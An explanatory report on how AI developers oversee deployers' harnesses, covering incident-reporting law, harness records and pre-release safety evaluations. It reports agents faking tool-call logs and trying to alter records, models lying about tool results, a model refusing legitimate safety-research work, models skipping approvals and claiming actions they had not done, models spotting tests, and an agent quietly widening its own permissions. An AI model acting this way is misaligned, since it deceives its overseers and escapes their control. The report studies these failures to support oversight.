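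Business customers get some extra protection. Under the 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI could ask a customer to suspend a single offending user before acting itself. If it suspended the customer, it had to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, except in urgent cases, and to restore access promptly once it had verified that the customer had fixed the problem. Verification is one of the few points at which a developer has both a reason to ask how a harness works and the leverage to get an answer. A toymaker that wants its access back has to show what it changed, though a deployer that can switch to another company's model may not bother.

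Anthropic publishes figures on its bans. The table combines those it released in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

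The low success rate may mean that the bans were mostly right, or that the reviewers rarely change their minds. We can infer little from it about the roughly 96% of banned accounts whose owners never appealed, many of whom may have been spammers who opened another account instead.

For harnesses, the bigger problem is that these totals don't separate API customers from people using the Claude app, or deliberate misuse from product failures. A ban on a company whose filter failed would count the same as a ban on a fraudster, and a warning that led a company to repair its harness wouldn't appear at all. OpenAI's moderation page gives no totals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports a figure for one narrow form of action, without a baseline, and says that regular reports will begin in early 2027. If those reports split enforcement by cause, they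 would be the first evidence from either company of how often deployers' mistakes lead to action.

### What models do with instructions they can't verify

Because developers know little about most deployments, they also train their models to handle not knowing the details of their deployment. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how each company wants its models to behave, both include rules for this.

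The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 compares a deployer to a fairly trusted employer. A new employee who is told not to discuss delivery dates would normally comply without demanding a reason, and Claude should do the same if a legitimate business could plausibly have one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it. If the shop's system prompt states that staff have already approved all refunds under $50, Claude can reasonably believe it, but Claude should not help users make nerve agents even if a prompt states that they are all licensed chemists with permission to do so. Deployers cannot override some protections for users. One is that Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, which partly makes up for a deployer ignoring its duty to disclose this.

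The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the deployer's and then the user's, while text inside tool results and quoted documents has no authority by default. This ranking depends on the harness putting each piece of text in the right place. If a shop's harness mistakenly pastes a customer's email into the system prompt, "refund me twice" gets the shop's authority, and the model can tell only from the wording that it came from someone else.

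Such rules let one model serve thousands of businesses that its developer has never examined. But they can only produce the behaviour that is best on average across the deployments that might send the same text. If two shops write in their prompts that employees approve refunds, the model will respond to both in the same way, even if the statement is true of only one.

Anthropic's constitution bases Claude's trust in deployers partly on their acceptance of the usage policy, which makes them responsible for using Claude appropriately. Claude is therefore relying on the deployer's promise, and in most cases Anthropic hasn't checked whether the deployer keeps it.

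### Whether deployers should have to disclose more

The case for light duties is stronger than a list of failures suggests. A full description of a harness would include prompts, tools and approval rules that a company may have spent years refining, and the developer may sell a rival product. A bank might have to reveal how its fraud controls work. A large firm could assign a lawyer to the paperwork, but a small shop has nobody to do it, and its programmer may change the system prompt every week. Developers with thousands of customers would struggle to read the descriptions, let alone check them. That may be why OpenAI abandoned registration in 2022.

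The contracts also protect customers by limiting how the developer can use their content. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could use customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and needed their explicit consent to use it to improve its products. A study of why customers' harnesses lose safety instructions might not fit any of the permitted purposes, and many customers would want to keep such research excluded.

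A developer can learn a good deal from very short questions. "Will children use this?" takes a second to answer, but OpenAI didn't ask PIRG's testers when they signed up. If they had answered honestly, OpenAI would have known to apply stricter checks to that account's traffic, and if they had lied, it would at least have had clear grounds for closing the account.

Reports of failures would probably be more useful than descriptions written in advance, because deployers often don't know where their harness is weak until it fails. They would also take less work, since a deployer whose agent never causes serious harm would never have to write one. OpenAI's cyber customers already accept a version of this duty to report. Developers could extend it to uses that require human review under their policies, since deployers already have to work out which rules apply to them there. For example, if an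 agent rejected insurance claims without the required review, the deployer would have to report it and state which model the agent ran on and which control had failed.

Some deployers would not report failures for fear of losing access, so a developer would need to treat failures that deployers report promptly more leniently than those it discovers itself. The developer might also be reluctant to receive the reports. For example, OpenAI's position that customers are solely responsible for outputs becomes harder to defend once it has several warnings on file about the same fault.

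## Legal duties and records of the harness

Legislators could require the reports that contracts leave out. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates both AI models and the products built on them, goes further than other laws in regulating the relationship between model developers and their customers. But most of its reporting requirements are for developers to inform their customers, or for companies to inform public authorities. When a developer supplies only the model, none of the Act's main reporting duties requires anyone to tell the developer that a harness has failed.

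The Act calls a company that develops a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI, a "provider". It also uses the term for a company that develops an AI system, such as a refund agent, and sells it or uses it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses such a system in its work. A shop that rents a refund agent from a software vendor is therefore only a deployer, while a shop that builds its own is also the system's provider.

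### What model developers must tell their customers

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the developer's main duty under the EU AI Act to companies that build on its model. The developer must give these companies enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act, though it may protect its trade secrets. Developers of open-source models with public weights are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

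The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the usage policy, the tools needed to integrate it, how it interacts with outside software, and the maximum size of its inputs. The programmer of the refund agent would learn the length of the context window, and so when the harness has to start compacting. The list doesn't include how well the model follows its instructions after compaction, or which harnesses the developer tested it in. A developer that knew of a serious weakness after compaction might still have to disclose it as a limitation.

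Article 25 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires the maker of a "high-risk" system and the company supplying its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance. The agreement could also cover reporting failures back to the model's developer, but the article doesn't require this.

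Article 25 also covers a company that puts a general-purpose product to a high-risk use, for example by using an AI office assistant to screen job applicants. That company becomes the provider of the resulting system. The original provider must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system, so a sentence in the product's terms may be enough to avoid it.

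### Where reports of failures go

Suppose an employer rents a recruitment agent from a software vendor, and the vendor's harness runs on Claude. Compaction drops an instruction to ignore applicants' ages, and the agent rejects people for being over 50. This could be a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports would then travel as follows:

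1. The employer must immediately tell the vendor, and then the national authority that supervises the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.
2. The vendor must report to the authority within 15 days of either company becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
3. The vendor must investigate and correct the fault. Before it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so it shouldn't quietly rewrite the prompt first.
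4. The authority must immediately notify the European Commission.

None of these steps involves Anthropic. The vendor might contact Anthropic voluntarily, particularly if it suspected the model was at fault, but it might also fix its compaction settings and say nothing.

If Anthropic had built the recruitment agent as well as the model, it would be the system's provider. It would then receive the employer's report and have to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A developer that supplied only the model could also learn of a failure from a regulator. An authority that can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

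The employer must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Developers typically keep prompts and replies for 30 days. If the employer noticed the rejections after three months, it might still be able to work out what happened from its own records, even though the developer's had expired.

None of these duties would help with the refund agent, because retail refunds aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The Kumma bear's status is less clear, because a toy's software can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health or safety, so a chatbot that tells a child how to light a match might qualify, even though it wasn't there to prevent danger. If a regulator agreed, and the bear met the Act's other conditions for high-risk products, FoloToy would have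 to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the model's developer.

### When the duties apply

The EU postponed many of these rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Documentation that model developers owe their customers | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
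| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, including deployers' reports and logs | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the article on incident reports, and the amendment didn't change that date. But the vendor's duty to report seems to have no practical effect before December 2027, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until then.

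Most systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. This rule is hard to apply to agents, whose prompts and permissions may change every week. Replacing an agent's compaction method could change its behaviour more than redesigning its interface, but the Act doesn't specify which counts as a significant design change.

### What the Code of Practice adds

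Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet it. Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

Signatories agree to keep monitoring their models after release. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults, and watching public forums. A developer that sells products built on its own model must also monitor the model inside them. It can do this much more thoroughly than it can monitor another company's harness through forums and feedback forms.

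The code's rules on incidents come closest to giving the developer a way to learn about other companies' harnesses. Signatories must look for incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, and make it easier for users and downstream companies to report them. But the code doesn't oblige customers to report anything. The vendor of the recruitment agent could ignore Anthropic's reporting form without breaking any promise, because only Anthropic signed the code.

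Once a developer knows that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to make a first report to the AI Office, depending on the harm. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, notes that the duty extends to a model "reasonably suspected" of having caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins objects that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, which gives developers some leeway. This leeway matters when a harness fails, because a developer could reasonably argue that the vendor's software caused the harm and that the model only responded to a faulty prompt.

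Signatories of the code should also evaluate a model under conditions that match its expected use, including equivalent scaffolding and access to tools. They can do this only for uses they know about, so a developer that learns little about its customers' harnesses could satisfy the code with test setups that resemble few of them.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that require developers to report the most serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

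| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers of such models, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident", with largely the same definition |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
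| Failure in another company's harness | Counts if the harm meets the definition | Counts if the harm meets the definition |
| Duty on the company running the harness | None | None |

California's definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model or by tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test and makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

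Neither law exempts a developer whose model runs in someone else's harness. If an agent escaped a hospital's control and injured a patient, the developer would probably have to report it even if the hospital's software had failed, though lawyers could argue about what "loss of control" means. But the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, Summer Yue's lost email and the Kumma conversations fall far below these thresholds.

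The hospital would have no duty under either law to tell the developer. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts if the developer doesn't hear about it. But SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents directly to the state, so California's government could know about a failure before the developer does.

### A standard record of the harness

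Even a timely report is of limited use if nobody can establish which harness was running. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record for identifying the harness, with 15 required fields and one optional field for industry-specific details. A company would fill in 12 of the required fields once for each release: the harness's name, its version, the model it runs, an entry for each of the eight harness components, and a list of the parts that may change. The other three describe a single run's starting configuration, any important changes during the run, and its state at the end.

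The table shows part of such a record for the refund agent, with invented details. A full record would also cover the other five components.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Refund agent 3.2, released November 9, 2026 |
| Model pairing | Model A, version 2, for the main loop; Model B, version 1, for summaries |
| Context and memory | Compacts at 100,000 tokens; keeps the system prompt but not employees' messages |
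| Operational knowledge | System prompt 14, including the thirty-day rule |
| Permission model | Refunds up to $50 are automatic; an employee approves larger ones |
| Declared changeable parts | A manager may change the refund limit; the agent may change nothing |
| Configuration at the start | Same as release 3.2 |
| Material changes | At 14:05 a manager raised the limit to $100 for faulty kettles; at 18:00 the manager restored it |
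| State at the end | Same as release 3.2; 212 refunds issued; logs kept |

If the agent refunded $80 at 15:00 without an employee's approval, an investigator with only the release entries would conclude that the permission check had failed. The record of changes would show that the check had worked and that a manager had allowed larger refunds that afternoon. HarnessCard, an earlier template for such records, describes a harness only once, at publication, so it would not include the manager's change.

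Tracking changes becomes more important when an agent can edit its own harness, as some coding agents can. Suppose the refund agent relaxed the check that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid, then gave a new tool access to the payment service, then switched off approvals for that tool. Each edit might look like routine maintenance, but together they would let the agent pay out any amount. Gertler and colleagues call this pattern "progressive envelope degradation" and argue that labelling every such edit "self-improvement" hides it.

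A change is important enough to record if it alters one of the eight components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The entry should give the old and new values, who requested the change, who authorised it and how long it lasted. The record leaves out ordinary outputs and tool calls, which keeps it short.

That choice makes failures caused by compaction harder to trace. When compaction removes an employee's instruction, "don't issue any until I confirm", the harness is following its settings, so the configuration hasn't changed and the record would probably contain no entry for the removal. An investigator would learn from the context field that employees' messages could disappear, but to show that this one did, the shop would also need the text from before and after the compaction.

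Companies would have to build much of this. In an example based on Claude Code's documentation, Gertler and colleagues found that the product produces none of the three run-level entries by itself, though someone could partly reconstruct the changes from its logs.

### What existing laws require of such a record

Gertler and colleagues conclude that no law they examined prescribes a common harness record. They considered the EU AI Act, SB 53, South Korea's AI Basic Act and Colorado's SB 26-189, which requires documentation of automated systems that influence important decisions about people.

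The gap is narrower in Europe, where the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to document how its software components fit together, which third-party models it uses, how people oversee it, and what changes the maker has planned or made. The system must also log events automatically throughout its life. A vendor that did all this properly would already have most of the material for a harness record. But the Act doesn't set a common format, so two vendors could describe the same permission rule in ways that are hard to compare, and it doesn't specifically require a record of each run's configuration.

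This documentation is for regulators, and the vendor has no general duty to give it to the model's developer. Gertler and colleagues expect operators of public leaderboards and large customers to do more to spread a standard record, by refusing to list or buy agents that lack one. They cite the "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components that the US government promoted through an executive order, as evidence that partial disclosure can make a supply chain easier to audit.

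### What agent makers publish

Without a legal requirement, companies publish little about the safety of their agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them on safety and evaluation, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

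The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%, compared with 17% of entries across all categories. Companies therefore disclosed much less about safety than about their products in general. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety report on the agent itself as well as on the underlying model. The index contains no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents.

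The index shows that a model developer can't rely on public documents to learn how its customers' agents work. This matters because nearly all 30 agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, since a bank's supplier may have excellent controls and describe them only to its customers. The index also covers large, well-known products and has little information on small deployers like the shop.

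Seven of the companies had published the source code of their agent framework or harness. Source code is better evidence than a description, but it doesn't reveal the prompt, tools and permissions that a particular customer has chosen. Customers can lack information too. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build their own agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use, while the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

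### Agent identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. If an agent acting on other people's websites carried an identifier, those affected could find out who is responsible for it.

ChatGPT Agent had the strongest identifier in the index. It digitally signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Seven of the 30 agents had published stable names and network addresses that sites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon has threatened to sue over Perplexity's Comet browser, which it accused of failing to identify itself as an agent.

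Identifiers would give developers a new source of reports. If an agent submitted false orders to a website, the site's owner could trace them to a company and complain within hours. But the signature shows only which product sent the request. To investigate a harness failure, the company would need to connect the signed request to a particular run and to a record of the model and settings used in it. Gertler and colleagues similarly argue that holding an agent responsible for an action requires identifying both its model and its harness.

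Activity logs can make that connection if they are accurate. In OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, agents shared techniques for faking tool calls so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. According to Gertler and colleagues, independent investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

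### Secrecy, security and self-written records

Gertler and colleagues say that public versions of a harness record can leave out source code and private prompts to protect trade secrets. A company could publish a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the shop recorded the hash of its system prompt in November, an investigator who received the prompt in January could confirm that it hadn't changed.

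A hash can hide a long prompt, but it gives little protection to a simple setting. Anyone could find the shop's refund limit by hashing every whole-dollar amount up to $1,000 and checking for a match. To prevent this, the shop would have to add a secret random string before hashing or keep the entry private. The limit is worth hiding because a fraudster who knows that refunds up to $50 are automatic will request slightly less. Detailed records of permissions and sandboxes could also help attackers, which is a good reason to show the full version only to auditors, regulators and perhaps the model's developer.

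Making sure the record is true is harder. If the harness writes its own record, an agent that can switch off an approval can also leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues recommend storing the record where the agent can add entries but not edit them, recording each change at the point where it takes effect, and regularly comparing the record with settings that a separate program has observed. They acknowledge that protected storage can't show that every event was captured. A company should also declare the parts it can't observe.

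When a deployer uses the developer's API, the developer could check part of the record. The developer's server could hash the system prompt and tool definitions in the shop's requests and compare the hashes with the shop's entries, without any employee reading the text. A mismatch would reveal an undeclared change within seconds. This check wouldn't work for the $50 rule or the sandbox, the two controls that would most limit the damage from a bad refund.

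For the shop, keeping a full record of every run is probably not worth the effort. The shop could keep a one-page description of each release, with a dated list of changes to the prompt, the tools and the refund limit. Most of the benefit would come from having that page ready when something went wrong. Complete records with independent checks are much easier to justify for a recruitment agent that rejects thousands of applicants, or for any agent that can rewrite its own permissions.

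## Testing models in realistic harnesses

Few deployers give a model's developer any record of their harness, so the developer has to imitate the deployment to learn how a new model will behave in use. It can replay old conversations using the new model, or run the model in a copy of a real harness and stage new situations. If another company hosts the model, the developer can also send that company test requests and compare the answers with those it gets when it runs the model itself.

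### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's replay method is called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message.
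2. It drops the current model's reply, and the unreleased model writes a new one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model checks each new reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real replies and compares the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned. The main test was GPT-5.4, and the forecasts for three earlier models were reconstructions. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026. After the model came out, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they looked at the results.

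### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which reuses prompts that once led to bad replies. It covers only disallowed content, such as hate and violence. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. The simulation therefore did better only on large changes, which matter most when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

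The simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (a test of whether it was better gave a p-value of 0.66). If *K* of *N* replies show the behaviour and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*. Lower is better, and a forecast close to zero is penalised heavily if the behaviour then occurs. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

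| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple, which an assumption of no change would have missed. It did worst against that assumption on fabricated facts, where it forecast that the rate would halve, but the rate rose. Without that behaviour, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than assuming no change, though excluding the worst result afterwards would make the comparison unfair. The evidence supports using the simulation to look for large changes, but not relying on any single number it produces.

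OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and states that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. An agent that deletes a company's database once in ten million conversations would probably never do so in the simulation.

### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have detected it before release. But for GPT-5.4, they forecast that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, and it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

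Either users had asked GPT-5.4 different questions, or the test setup had differed from ChatGPT. To find out which, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. Because the model and questions matched real use, any remaining difference would point to the setup. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the setup. They estimate that the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's environment.

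They suspect the main fault was that they generated the test replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. They don't explain how the difference hid calculator hacking in particular. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so a browser that worked differently in the test could plausibly have hidden it.

OpenAI trained the model, wrote ChatGPT's harness and had the real conversations, but its copy of ChatGPT was inaccurate enough to cause an error this large. A developer that imitates a customer's harness has far less information to work from.

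### What the main experiments left out

The main experiments contain no API, ChatGPT Enterprise or Codex traffic. They also exclude employees' chats, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A product like the refund agent or the Kumma bear could not have been in the sample, so the results provide little evidence about harnesses that outside deployers run.

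In principle, OpenAI could replay API requests in the same way if it had stored their text and had customers' permission to use it for research. Replay would still miss failures caused by compaction, because any instruction that compaction had dropped would also be missing from the replayed request.

### Simulated tools and public chats

Agents are harder to replay than chats because the new model may call tools that the old one didn't. If an unreleased model used live systems, it could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4.

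The model that simulated the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge built on GPT-5.4 then compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

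This is the most encouraging result for simulating agents, but OpenAI used only sessions for which it had the complete code. OpenAI wouldn't have the refund agent's code, so the simulator could generate a believable "Refund of $80 issued" when the real shop would have held the refund for an employee.

Outside researchers usually have no private traffic. Williams and colleagues tested a public alternative by replaying 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. Old public chats are therefore useful for a rough check on a chatbot, but nobody has yet shown that they can predict how agents behave.

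### A copy of Claude Code

Replay can't test situations that haven't come up yet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated that job for four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

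Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In a Petri audit, one model plays the user and invents the tool results while another model is tested. Petri's scenes were often unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output. To improve them, the researchers intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and worked out which tools it has and how it manages context. They used what they learned to imitate a version of Claude Code running inside Anthropic.

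A developer could copy the visible parts of its customers' harnesses in the same way, from the requests they send to its API.

The simulated tasks included choosing monitors for another model and preparing data to train that model not to protect itself. In some runs, the model under test was told that the research was about a model with its own name. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of those and found only false alarms.

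Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work openly, sometimes because they objected to reducing a model's autonomy. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a researcher's real request for help formatting the study's scenario descriptions. Open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but it would still slow down a company that relied on these models for safety research.

The absence of sabotage is only modest evidence of safety. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. They couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, and they tested a limited set of tasks.

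### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues separated clues in the environment, such as a fake-looking file, from clues in the task itself, such as an unusually good opportunity for sabotage. They ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulation and asked models to tell the results from real Claude Code sessions. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. When the simulation ran the sabotage tasks, models could still tell the results from real sessions. This may be partly unavoidable, since few real users ask for help with anything so sensitive.

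Newer models are harder to convince that a test is real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran audits inside the real Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, using a tool called DISH that intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model. The model receives the product's own system prompt and tool definitions while the auditor controls the situation. Afterwards, a copy of the tested model compared the audit with a real conversation and chose the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about 50% of the time.

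| Model | Audit chosen: standard Petri | Audit chosen: real harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and even these models usually picked the real conversation. The audits involved dramatic situations, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 ordinary Claude Code tasks. Even with the best single technique, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the audit over the real conversation less than 20% of the time. These results may differ from the institute's because models have become better at spotting simulations, but the two studies also used different prompts and transcripts.

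These percentages probably exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a model that can pick out an audit when asked to make the comparison may not suspect one while it is working. But the real harness didn't reduce how often models said unprompted that they might be in a test.

Real materials can help more in a narrower setting. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the audit's share from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of whether models cheat on coding tasks. Telling a model that it has been deployed does much less. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this in a system prompt still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%.

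Ahlqvist and colleagues had more success with a second technique, in which a copy of the tested model criticises each of the auditor's moves and then picks the most realistic version. On a wider set of audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 10% to 26%. It also changed the misbehaviour they found, so a developer that used only audits without this technique might have prepared for the wrong failures. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful steps hidden in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps and reported actions it had not performed. GPT-5.5 became less likely to take drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, and raised its concerns internally.

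Deployment Simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests because its conversations are real up to the last message. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests and 5.4% of genuine ones, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional evaluations. The method can't easily create a rare emergency, so developers have reason to use audits as well.

### Describing the test setup

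A test result is hard to interpret unless you know which harness the model ran in. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 mobile programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside testers to choose the harness according to the claim they want to make:

- **What a model can do.** Testers should use the strongest harness that a capable user would reasonably have. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness compacted the history, so a harness without compaction would have understated its ability.
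- **Which of two models is better.** Both should run in the same harness or set of harnesses, with the same tasks, scoring and budget.
- **Whether safeguards hold.** Testers should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount. The UK institute used Codex to build a custom harness that carried one successful jailbreak of GPT-5.5 across many requests.

OpenAI also wants testers to report the model's settings, tools, safeguards and budget, and to explain how they looked for misleading results. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR disqualified successes in which the model exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

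OpenAI asks people who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, because customers are likely to use it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, argues against using product harnesses because they change between releases, so nobody can reproduce a score after an update, and because the score reflects the harness's engineering as well as the model. The benchmark instead runs every model through the same published code. This is better for ranking models, but a developer that wants to know what Codex users will experience has to test in Codex. Recording the exact version used would at least let readers know which product a score describes.

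In a footnote, OpenAI says its advice doesn't settle how to test for misalignment, or for what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Most of the failures in refund agents, toys and coding tools involve such tendencies, and the strongest harness isn't obviously the right one for studying them. To find out whether a model will delete a database without asking, a developer should probably also test it in the poorly designed harnesses that some of its customers use.

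### Checking companies that host a model

The developer of an open-weight model also can't be sure that third-party hosts run the model correctly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, received many complaints about how its K2 model called tools. It found large differences between hosts and began to test the hosts from outside.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to Moonshot's own API and to each company that hosts K2. It checks whether the host's copy calls a tool in the same cases as the official model, and whether each call follows the required format. It measures how well the two agree on when to call a tool with an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the host's tool calls that the official model also made, and *R* is the share of the official model's tool calls that the host's copy also made.

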